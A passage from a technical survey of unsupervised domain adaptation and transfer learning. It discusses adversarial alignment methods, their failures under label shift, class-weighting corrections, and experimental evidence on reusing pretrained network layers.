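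CDAN depends on the predictions being roughly right. It also has the same limit as joint adaptation networks. Once the feature distributions match exactly across domains, the distributions of feature-prediction products match too, even if every target class is aligned with the wrong source class. Before that point, conditioning changes which differences the discriminator can use.

Two other methods drop the domain discriminator and use disagreement between label classifiers. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), or MCD, trains two classifiers that share one feature extractor, and repeats three steps. The first step trains the extractor and both classifiers on the source labels. The second freezes the extractor and trains the classifiers to disagree about target images while staying accurate on the source. The third freezes the classifiers and trains the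 extractor to reduce the disagreement. Suppose one classifier gives a city image a 90% probability of showing a hazard and the other gives it 40%. Their disagreement is 0.5, and the third step trains the extractor to move the image's features to where the two agree.

The number of extractor updates in the third step is a hyperparameter. The MCD paper reports that a gradient reversal layer removes the need for it by combining the steps into one, with about the same accuracy at labelling the pixels of street scenes.

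Margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) stays closer to the theory. The Ben-David distance searches over all pairs of classifiers, while MDD fixes one of them as the classifier $h$ that the network actually uses. A second classifier $h'$ then looks for

$$\max_{h'}\ \big[\,\text{disagreement}_T(h,h') - \text{disagreement}_S(h,h')\,\big],$$

and the extractor makes this gap smaller. MDD measures disagreement by margins, meaning how far one class scores above the others, so that its guarantee covers problems with many classes.

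The running example shows how this differs from DANN. Suppose every classifier flags features above some threshold, and $h$ has its threshold at 0. With the source at −1 and 1 and the target at −3 and 3, the Ben-David distance is at its maximum of 2, and a good discriminator separates the domains completely. But no threshold disagrees with $h$ more often on the target than on the source, so a gap based on simple disagreement is 0. Two MCD classifiers that are both right on the source also agree at −3 and 3. Neither method therefore changes these features, which $h$ already classifies correctly.

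CyCADA aligns pixels as well as features. Aligning features can miss low-level differences such as colour and texture, so CyCADA first trains a GAN to redraw labelled source images in the style of the target, for example by turning day scenes into night scenes. A cycle loss requires a second network to recover the original image from the redrawn one. Another loss penalises the GAN when a classifier trained on the source labels the two versions differently, which discourages the GAN from erasing a labelled object, such as a fallen branch, when it changes the lighting. The label classifier then trains on the redrawn images, and a discriminator aligns their features with those of real target images. Developers can spot some errors by looking at the redrawn images, which is hard to do with feature vectors, but they have several more networks to keep in balance.

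These methods don't protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of adapted model, including CDAN and MDD, on four benchmarks, and target accuracy fell steeply for all of them. Adding the standard defence, which trains the network to give altered images the same predictions as clean ones, improved resistance only a little and lowered accuracy on clean images. Without target labels, the network can also satisfy this training objective by giving both versions of an image the same wrong prediction.

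### Results from 2025 and 2026

DANN still does well against newer methods under some conditions. Chaddad and colleagues compared six methods on Modern Office-31, which adds a domain of synthetic images to the Amazon, SLR and webcam pictures. Over the twelve transfers, a pretrained ResNet-50 without adaptation averaged 75.7%. DANN averaged 85.1%, the best result and a gain of 9.4 points. Deep CORAL added 0.4 points and DAN added 2.2, while DSAN and DCAN, two newer methods that match each class separately with the MMD, each added about 6. DANN's gain over the unadapted network averaged 14.5 points on the six transfers to or from synthetic images and 4.3 on the other six.

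The figures are the highest test accuracies reached at any point during training. Identifying that point requires target labels, which the developers of an unsupervised method would not have. Reporting the peak overstates every method's accuracy, but probably most for methods whose accuracy fluctuates during training, as it tends to with adversarial methods.

The same study includes a case of negative transfer. On chest X-rays, DANN scored below the unadapted network with all three architectures tested (91.4% against 93.7% with ResNet-50). The two domains were the training and test sets of a single collection, so there may have been little shift to correct.

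Researchers have adapted object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, by attaching discriminators at several depths. *RT-DATR* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds three to a real-time transformer detector. The first compares local image features position by position, with extra weight inside object boxes. For unlabelled target images, it uses the detector's own predicted boxes when their confidence exceeds 50%. The second compares features of the whole scene, and the third compares features of individual detected objects. The finished detector runs as fast as before because it uses the discriminators only in training.

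The test measured transfer from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, to a version with simulated fog. The usual score, mean average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. It rose from 42.6 to 52.7 with a ResNet-50 backbone, and from 35.6 to 50.4 with the smaller ResNet-34. Alignment does not account for the whole gain, because the method also adds a loss that encourages consistent predictions. The shift is also favourable, because adding fog to a street scene leaves the objects and their proportions unchanged.

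In October 2026, Jiao, Kang and colleagues proposed JCAR, which learns features without source labels, in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The first stage trains on unlabelled images from both domains, combining a domain discriminator with contrastive learning, which gives two altered versions of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. The second stage freezes the features and trains a classifier on labelled source images. Contrastive learning lets the structure of the target data shape the features, whereas in DANN the target data affects them only through the discriminator.

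All the networks in the main experiments were trained from scratch. Among the ResNet methods, JCAR had the best accuracy on four of the six Office-31 transfers, but DANN did so much better on the other two, between SLR and webcam, that it averaged 29% to JCAR's 25%. Source-only training averaged 15%. On Office-Home, the ResNet version of JCAR fell below source-only training on all six transfers. Versions based on a vision transformer did better, beating the same network without JCAR on four of six Office-31 transfers and five of six Office-Home transfers.

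These baselines are very weak. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet averages about 76% on Office-31 without adaptation, so a lead of two or three points at 10% accuracy is little help to a practitioner choosing a method.

JCAR also comes with a theorem. It assumes, among other things, that feature distributions and the relation between features and labels match across the domains. With $m$ labelled source images and enough unlabelled ones, the excess error then shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of features $d$ and not on the number of input dimensions $p$. The catch is in how many unlabelled images are enough. For functions of smoothness $\beta$, the theorem requires at least

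$$n = m^{\,2(\beta+p+d+2)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, $d = 4$ and $p = 100$, the exponent is 27, so 1,000 labelled images would require $10^{81}$ unlabelled ones.

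## Why can perfectly aligned features still give wrong predictions?

Mapping-based and adversarial methods lower the first two terms of the Ben-David bound, the source error and the distance between domains. They do not account for the third term, $e^*$, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both domains. This term may rise as the features change.

### A perfect match with every label reversed

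*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so $e^* = 0$.

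Now suppose that the feature extractor computes

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \le 0, \\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

The features of both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1. Every distance between them is zero, and no discriminator can do better than a coin toss. But the labels disagree everywhere. The feature 0.8, for example, comes from the source input −0.2, whose label is 1, and from the target input 1.8, whose label is 0. Any prediction at 0.8 is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the same goes for every other feature, so for every classifier $h$

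$$\text{err}_S(h) + \text{err}_T(h) = 1.$$

A classifier with no source error misclassifies every target example. The bound still holds because $e^*$ has risen from 0 to 1. Training doesn't reveal this rise, because the source error and the distance are both zero and measuring $e^*$ requires target labels.

The extractor would have worked if it had sent each source input to $x + 1$ and each target input to $2 - x$. The features would still lie evenly between 0 and 1, but the label would be 1 above 1/2 in both domains. Both maps minimize the training objective, but this one gives a target error of 0% and the earlier one gives 100%.

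### Different class proportions force errors

The errors in that example come from an unlucky choice of map, but when class proportions differ between domains, every map that aligns the features exactly causes errors.

Suppose half of the source images show hazards, but only 20% of the city's do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier flags the same share $q$ of images in each. Its error is at least $|0.5 - q|$ on the source and at least $|0.2 - q|$ in the city, so

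$$\text{err}_S + \text{err}_T \ge |0.5 - q| + |q - 0.2| \ge 0.3.$$

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for two groups of people instead of two domains. It studies networks whose predictions must not depend on group membership, but the mathematics is the same. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the source error is zero, all of the error occurs on the target. In our example, that is 30 percentage points. Out of 1,000 city images, the detector flags 500, although only 200 show hazards, so at least 300 are false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 20%.

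Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\text{err}_S + \text{err}_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\text{JS}}(\text{features})\big)^2.$$

Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do. It is weak even when the features are perfectly aligned. If hazards make up 50% of one domain and 20% of the other, it guarantees only that the error is at least 3.7 points.

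The simpler argument also extends to imperfect alignment. If no set of features differs in probability by more than $\delta$ between the domains, the flagged shares differ by at most $\delta$, and the errors in the two domains add up to at least $0.3 - \delta$. As training reduces $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0, this minimum total error rises from 0 to 30 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on four transfers among the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but unstable adversarial training could also produce it.

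Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of label shift more cleanly by testing the same domains with and without it. On synthetic data with two equally common classes in the source and a 90:10 split in the target, source-only training reached 89.4% target accuracy and DANN reached 59.1%. By the argument above, a perfectly aligned network with no source error can reach at most 60%. When the target classes were balanced too, DANN exceeded 99%.

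They also transferred between MNIST and USPS, keeping either all ten digits in the target or only five. The table gives target accuracy in percent. The last row shows their method, relaxed alignment.

| Method | MNIST to USPS, all digits | Only 0–4 | Only 5–9 | USPS to MNIST, all digits | Only 0–4 | Only 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 66.7 | 74.3 | 59.5 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 |
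| DANN | 78.5 | 50.0 | 28.2 | 81.9 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| Relaxed alignment | 82.0 | 81.0 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 41.1 |

DANN helped in both directions when the target had all ten digits. When five were missing, it caused negative transfer in three of four cases.

### Lost information and missing coverage

Alignment can also fail by discarding details needed for prediction. Suppose a feature extractor gives potholes and shadows the same feature. Of the source images with that feature, 90% show potholes, but in the city only 20% do. Each image has the same correct label in both domains, so covariate shift holds for the images. It no longer holds for the features, because the probability that the feature indicates a hazard differs between the domains.

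Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that covariate shift is guaranteed to hold after the mapping only if the map is invertible, meaning that the image can be recovered from its features. They also prove that fixing one feature extractor, rather than considering the full class of networks, can only lower the Ben-David distance and raise $e^*$. The methods therefore reduce a measurable distance but may also raise $e^*$, which can't be measured.

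Aligned features can give wrong predictions even when a perfect aligned representation exists. In one of their examples, inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. An extractor that keeps only the vertical coordinate aligns the domains and allows perfect predictions in both. One that keeps only the horizontal coordinate aligns them equally well and allows perfect source predictions, but the resulting classifier gets every target label wrong.

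Johansson and colleagues argue that exact alignment is often the wrong goal, because the source only needs to include every kind of example found in the target. Suppose the source has 90% day images and 10% night images. A city with 30% day and 70% night differs from it by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a classifier that is right on all source images is right there too. Another city with 72% day, 8% night and 20% snow differs by only 0.2, but the source has no snow images, so the same classifier may be wrong on up to 20% of that city's images.

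Their bound on the target error reflects this:

$$\text{err}_T \le \text{weighted source error} + d_{\text{supp}} + \eta.$$

The weights are importance weights wherever the source has enough examples, and 1 elsewhere. The term $d_{\text{supp}}$ measures how much more of the target than of the source falls where source examples are scarce. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra target error caused by lost information. An invertible map makes $\eta$ zero but cannot improve coverage. Estimating $\eta$ requires target labels, so this bound also has a term that training cannot control. Johansson and colleagues suggest a reconstruction loss, which penalises features from which a second network cannot rebuild the image.

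In their experiment, both domains were MNIST, but they removed more and more digit classes from the target. The source still covered the whole target, so source-only training should have done well. DANN got steadily worse as they removed classes. When they froze DANN's features and retrained the classifier on target labels, accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on the target. The features still distinguished the digits, but the source classifier mislabeled them. Lost information seems to have mattered less here than matching the wrong classes. The example from Zhao and colleagues is similar, since a classifier that predicts 1 below 1/2 would label every target feature correctly.

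### Classes that occur in only one domain

Removing digits from the target creates a partial domain adaptation problem. The source still contains every target class, but exact alignment spreads target images over all the source classes, including those absent from the target. If the source has ten equally common digits and the target has only five of them, a perfectly aligned network with no source error misclassifies at least half of the target images.

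In open-set adaptation, the target has classes that the source lacks, such as deer. Alignment places these among the hazards or the clear images. The network can't learn to recognise deer from the source labels, so the usual aim is to put all unfamiliar classes into one "unknown" class.

*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) treats both cases as extreme label shift and calls a class "private" if only one domain has it. Most methods first separate out the private examples and then align the rest. For partial adaptation, many methods give private source examples very small weights. Ren and colleagues argue that learning good weights generally requires a negligible gap between the domains, and that such a small gap removes much of the need for adaptation.

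Other methods score how unfamiliar each example looks and treat it as private if the score exceeds a threshold. This works if examples of a shared class always differ less from each other than from private ones. But suppose night photographs of cars lie 5 units from day photographs of cars, while wolves, a private class, lie 2 units from dogs, a shared one. Any threshold low enough to reject the wolves also rejects the night photographs of cars.

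Ren and colleagues assume only that the ordering holds locally. For example, a dog should be nearer to other dogs than to wolves, regardless of the distances among cars. Their method uses a form of optimal transport that forbids matches between different labels and lets a point send or receive less than its full share of mass. They identify private examples from the amount of mass transported. Since the target has no labels, the method uses the network's predictions instead, so early mistakes can still cause wrong matches.

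### Weighting classes before aligning them

If unequal class proportions cause the errors, the developers can correct the proportions first. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, base this approach on an assumption they call generalised label shift. Unlike ordinary label shift, it requires each class to look alike in both domains only in the features, not in the images:

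$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

The target features are then a mixture of the source's classes in different proportions. Weighting the source classes by importance, 0.4 for hazards and 1.6 for clear images, makes the two mixtures equal, so aligning the weighted source with the city no longer forces errors.

After each epoch, the method re-estimates the weights with a version of black box shift estimation and uses them in the discriminator's loss. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, when generalised label shift holds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the highest error rate on any one source class.

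Matching the weighted source to the target is not enough to establish generalised label shift. One sufficient extra condition is that the feature space divides into one region per class, each containing all the examples of its class from both domains, but checking this requires target labels.

The procedure is also circular, because the weight estimates are reliable only once the classes match, and matching the classes requires the weights. Suppose ordinary alignment finishes before the weights are estimated, with no source error. The detector flags half of the city's images, so the equation gives both classes a weight of 1 and the correction has no effect. The correction therefore has to take effect before the wrong match is complete.

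It often did so in their experiments. They removed 70% of the source examples in half of the classes, which lowered DANN's average accuracy on transfers between MNIST and USPS from 93.2% to 83.2%. Estimated weights raised the 83.2% by 9.3 points. On VisDA with the same kind of imbalance, accuracy was 49.0% without adaptation, 52.9% with DANN, 60.2% with estimated weights and 62.1% with the true weights. These, too, are peak test accuracies.

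*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, had less favourable results. It tested 13 methods on 560 source-target pairs built from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, varying the target's class proportions by resampling. Under severe shifts, popular methods often did worse than source-only training, including methods that do not align features. The weighted version of CDAN also often failed to beat it.

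Garg and colleagues found a simpler correction that worked better. Before each epoch, they balance the source classes using their labels and the target classes using the network's predictions. After training, they estimate the target's class proportions and adjust the classifier's output to match. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the source and target had the same proportions.

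Balancing by predictions works well only if the predictions are already fairly good. If a detector flags 98% of hazards and 2% of clear images, balancing raises the share of hazards in the city's training images from 20% to 46%, close to the source's 50%. If it flags 90% of hazards and 20% of clear images, the share rises only to 28%, and most of the mismatch remains.

### Matching each class separately

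CDAN also gives the discriminator the network's predictions, and relies on most of them being right. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that their lower bound also applies to CDAN, because the discriminator's input determines the predicted class, so an exact match of that input across domains makes the predicted class proportions equal. CDAN still lost less accuracy than DANN when source digits were removed, averaging 88.2% against 83.2%, and estimated weights raised CDAN's average to 93.2%.

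Even with perfect knowledge of the target classes, no method could match both the individual classes and the overall feature distributions. Let $a(z)$ be the feature distribution of hazards and $b(z)$ that of clear road, the same in both domains. Overall alignment then requires

$$0.5\,a(z) + 0.5\,b(z) = 0.2\,a(z) + 0.8\,b(z),$$

which holds only if $a = b$. But then hazards and clear road have the same features, and no classifier can separate them. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, extend this conflict to any number of classes, provided that no class's feature distribution is a linear combination of the others. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a parallel result for fairness: when outcome rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class removes all predictive signal. Under label shift, a loss that penalises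 both gaps therefore works against class separation.

Even when the features of each class match exactly across domains, the class proportions still need correcting, because the same feature can indicate a hazard with a different probability in each domain, as the dark patch did. Luo and Ren prove that no feature map can remove this difference, and that matching the classes and using the correct weights is enough to make the weighted source error equal the target error.

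They also describe this correction as necessary, but in a limited sense. If the classes do not match, and the features differ between domains no more than the weighted class proportions do, then the probability of a label given the features also differs between domains. The predictions may still be right. In the running example with headlight reflections, neither class matches across the domains, but a threshold at 0 is always right. That example also violates the condition on how much the features can differ.

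### Requiring coverage instead of equality

Relaxed alignment, the method of Wu and colleagues in the digit table, doesn't estimate class weights. Its penalty is zero whenever

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1 + \beta \quad \text{for every feature } z.$$

The source may then have features that are rare or absent in the target. If hazards appear in 50% of source images and 20% of target images, clear images are 1.6 times as common in the target, so $\beta = 0.6$ is large enough. One version sorts the source examples in each batch by the discriminator's output and keeps the fraction $1/(1+\beta)$ that looks most like the target. With $\beta = 1$, it leaves half of the source examples out of the comparison, so training does not push the extractor to move target images towards them.

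On the synthetic data with a 90:10 target, this version reached 99.9%, compared with DANN's 59.1%. The digit table shows the version with $\beta = 4$, which beat source-only training in all six columns. But when USPS and MNIST both had all ten digits, it scored 75.6% against DANN's 81.9%, so the extra freedom lowers accuracy when exact alignment would have been suitable. Some other versions were unstable, including one that averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 41 points between runs.

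Coverage alone does not prevent reversed labels, so the guarantee needs another assumption. A chain of small steps through target examples of the same class must link nearly every target example to one that the source also covers. Suppose the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target has medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized cats link the large cats to the source's cats. If the feature extractor's output changes gradually with the input and keeps the source classes well apart, it cannot map the large cats to the dogs' features, because a small step in the chain would have to cross the gap between the classes. The assumption fails in the example with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, because the domains don't touch.

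### Keeping the target classes apart

A different response is to add a loss that preserves class information in the target features. In *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish transferable features, which contain little information specific to one domain, from discriminative features, which retain the information needed for the labels. Training on source labels encourages the network to keep that information for source images, but the usual objective has no equivalent term for target images. Qiang and colleagues conclude that alignment with a source loss improves transferability in both domains but discriminability only in the source.

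The method adds a contrastive loss for target discriminability and a relaxed alignment distance. The relaxation is useful even when class proportions are the same in both domains overall, because they vary between batches. With two equally common classes and 32 images from each domain in a batch, the share of hazards typically differs between the domains by about 10 percentage points.

The theory assumes that the domains differ by covariate shift, that they have the same label distribution, and that each domain's images fully determine the labels. It also uses the information that a source image and a target image share, which makes sense if the images come in pairs, such as Qiang and colleagues' example of an X-ray and an MRI scan of the same patient. In most domain adaptation the images are unpaired, and two images drawn independently share no information in this sense. The theory therefore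 explains the extra loss less directly than it appears to.

Separating the target classes also doesn't ensure that they get the right labels. A feature extractor that swaps hazards and clear road keeps the two groups perfectly distinct, but the classifier then mislabels both. Johansson and colleagues' retrained classifiers are evidence that this matters in practice, because they could still recover the digit classes where DANN failed.

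### When alignment is still reasonable

The transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M is a favourable case for feature alignment. No grey MNIST image looks like an MNIST-M image, so importance weights on raw images cannot help. But both datasets contain the same digits in the same proportions, the coloured background is irrelevant to the label, and a source-only network already classifies more than half of the target images correctly. DANN's gain of 24 points in the original experiments is consistent with this. Johansson and colleagues take such results as evidence that a good shared representation exists for this task, although training may not find it.

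If the source data already cover the target data and images relate to labels in the same way in both, source-only training or weighting is easier to justify than aligning features. If class proportions may differ, it makes sense to correct for that before aligning features.

Developers can check for misalignment without target labels by comparing predicted class proportions before and after alignment. Suppose 20% of the city images show hazards, and a source-only detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the clear images. It then flags 22% of all images. If an aligned detector flags nearly 50%, matching the share of hazards in the source data, alignment has probably moved the features of some clear images in among those of hazards. This check would miss the error if alignment swapped two equally common classes, because the proportions would stay the same, but a few labelled target images would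 reveal the swap.

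## Which parts of a pretrained network can be reused on a new task?

Alignment methods are designed to work without target labels. If the city labels a few hundred of its own images, the developers can instead adjust a pretrained network. They then have to decide which layers to adjust.

The smallest change keeps every pretrained layer frozen and trains only a new final classifier, or head. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the frozen layers compute for an image, training solves

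$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i \ell\big(W\phi(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big)$$

with $\phi$ fixed. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a head with one output for "hazard" and one for "clear" has $2 \times 2{,}048 + 2 = 4{,}098$ adjustable numbers, while the whole network has more than 23 million. Training is quick, because the developers need to compute each image's features only once. But the head can use only what the features contain. If the frozen layers give ice and wet paint the same vector, no head can tell them apart.

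Partial fine-tuning also trains some of the pretrained layers, usually the last few. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, starting from their pretrained values and often with a lower learning rate than in pretraining. Both can produce features that the original network lacked, but a network with 23 million adjustable weights can fit 500 training images perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Another option is to freeze the network and insert small trainable modules, which change the features with far fewer adjustable weights.

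### Copying the first layers

The first layer of an image network nearly always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task, while the last layer's outputs stand for particular classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured where in the network the features change from general to task-specific.

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two tasks, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each task. For every $n$ from 1 to 7, they copied the first $n$ layers of network A and froze them. They then added new layers with random weights on top and trained those layers on task B. If this network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for B.

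If it did worse, the copied features were not necessarily to blame. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first $n$ layers of network B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B again. A good set of upper layers for these features certainly exists, because network B had one before the researchers discarded it. Any loss in the control therefore comes from a failure to find such layers again. Writing $A_n$ and $B_n$ for the networks with $n$ frozen layers from A and from B, the total loss splits into two parts:

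$$\text{acc}(B) - \text{acc}(A_n) = \underbrace{\text{acc}(B) - \text{acc}(B_n)}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(B_n) - \text{acc}(A_n)}_{\text{specialised features}}.$$

Network B classified 62.5% of its test images correctly. The first two layers transferred from A with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four or more reduced it considerably. With three to five copied layers, most of the loss also appeared in the control, apparently because neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other in ways that new upper layers could not relearn. With seven copied layers, the control recovered nearly full accuracy, so specialised features caused almost all of the 8-point loss.

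Splitting ImageNet's classes at random makes the two tasks similar, since each gets about half of the cat classes. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 classes of man-made things in one task and 449 classes of natural things in the other, the accuracy loss with seven copied layers rose to about 25 points. Even these features were much better than random ones, as freezing three or more layers at random weights gave accuracy close to chance.

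Fine-tuning removed the loss entirely. When the layers copied from A continued to train on B, the network beat one trained only on B by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points with five or more copied layers. Longer training explains little of this gain, because the network still beat a fine-tuned control with the same amount of training by 1.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. This is surprising because task B had hundreds of thousands of labelled images of its own.

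Each network took nine and a half days to train, so the experiment included few runs for each number of layers, all with one architecture. Both tasks also used photographs from the same collection, so the task changed much more than the camera or the lighting. The results therefore give the city no reason to assume that early layers should stay frozen when day turns to night.

### How much the source network matters

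Networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to transfer better. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 image datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. They measured accuracy in log odds, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%, and averaged it over the datasets. This average had a correlation with ImageNet accuracy of 0.99 when they trained new heads on frozen features and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network. Because the correlations use each network's average over the datasets, the best network on ImageNet may not be the best on a particular dataset.

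The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings. With publicly available weights, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the low correlation to four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on frozen-feature transfer was about as large as the difference between the worst and best of the 16 networks, which scored 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet. The effect was much smaller after full fine-tuning.

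Full fine-tuning beat frozen features in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset. But when Kornblith and colleagues cut the datasets to between 47 and 800 examples, training a new head on frozen features worked as well as fine-tuning or better. A city with 500 labelled images might reasonably start with frozen features.

Fine-tuning also beat training from random weights in 189 of the 192 combinations, though sometimes only slightly. On Stanford Cars, the best network reached 93.3% accuracy with pretraining and 92.7% without it. On a dataset of aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars does, but it groups them into 10 broad classes, while Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. A network can therefore do well in pretraining without learning to tell one model year from the next. Pretrained networks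 did train faster, getting close to their best result in 26 epochs on average over the datasets, compared with 444 from random weights.

### When training from scratch catches up

With enough labelled target data, pretraining may only save training time. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained object detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per image, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. For the random start, they changed the usual procedure only by using a form of normalisation that works with small batches and by training for longer.

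After 180,000 steps, the pretrained ResNet-50 detector had an average precision of 40.3, and the one trained from scratch had 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Stopping at the usual point would have made training from scratch look worse, when it was only slower. The longer schedule also processes about as many pixels as the pretrained approach once ImageNet pretraining is counted. Based on the image sizes and numbers of epochs in the paper, pretraining followed by fine-tuning processes about 9.4 trillion pixels, and the long run from scratch about 9.1 trillion.

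He and colleagues then reduced the number of training images.

| COCO training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

A detector trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one with 10,000 images, but much worse with 3,500. For the smaller sets, He and colleagues tuned the settings for the pretrained detector, but tuning them for the detector trained from scratch only raised its score with 1,000 images from 3.5 to 5.4.

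The number of images only roughly predicts where this break occurs. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, with 15,000 training images, training from scratch still reached only 77.6, compared with 82.7 for pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that the images contained too few objects. VOC has 2.3 labelled objects per image, or about 35,000 in total, while the 10,000 COCO images have about 70,000.

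*Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) repeated the comparison with vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Convolutional networks, by contrast, are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Pretraining made COCO training about four times as fast, but networks pretrained on ImageNet labels finished with lower scores than randomly initialised ones.

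### What medical images gain from ImageNet

Starting from ImageNet weights became standard practice for medical images, even though they look very little like ImageNet photographs. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this practice on about 250,000 photographs of the retina, training networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. ResNet-50 reached 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without. A convolutional network with a twentieth of the weights reached 95.8% either way. On chest X-rays, pretraining brought small gains for some conditions and small losses for others.

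Raghu and colleagues also asked what the pretrained weights contributed apart from their features. For each layer, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. This destroys the pretrained features but keeps the scale of the weights. The table gives the AUC in percent for ResNet-50 on retinal images.

| Training images | Random weights | Pretrained scale only | Pretrained weights |
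|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not reported | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the scale alone provided 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining. It also made training considerably faster.

Feature reuse was mostly limited to the lowest layers. When Raghu and colleagues varied how many layers they copied, the first layer alone gave the largest single increase in training speed. In that layer, edge detectors generated from a formula worked as well as pretrained ones. The researchers could also halve the width of the higher layers and start them from random weights without losing accuracy or speed. These results mainly concern training speed. With 5,000 images, copying only the first layer raised the AUC from 92.2% to 92.9%, but copying every layer raised it to 94.6%.

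Some of the gain from pretraining with 5,000 images probably arises because ResNet-50 is large for such a small dataset. Two smaller networks reached 93.6% from random weights, and pretraining added no more than 0.3 points. The pretrained ResNet-50 still had the best result, so a hospital with few images would have reason to use it.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that the benefit of reusing features depends on the architecture and the data. Where convolutional networks gained little from pretraining, most of the gain again came from the scale of the weights. But a vision transformer gained a lot on chest X-rays and tissue images, all of it from reusing features. On photographs of skin lesions, the dataset closest to ImageNet, every architecture benefited from reusing features. These results are a reason not to extend Raghu and colleagues' finding to all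 medical imaging, or to transformers.

### Choosing layers by the kind of shift

When the task stays the same but the images change, it can be better to retrain the early layers and keep the late ones, the reverse of the usual practice. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on a large source dataset and then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set, leaving the rest frozen.

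A two-layer network shows why the right block depends on the shift. Let it compute $f(x) = v^\top \text{relu}(Bx)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose it is perfect on the source. If a new camera distorts every image by an invertible matrix, so that $x_T = Ax_S$, the first layer can undo the distortion:

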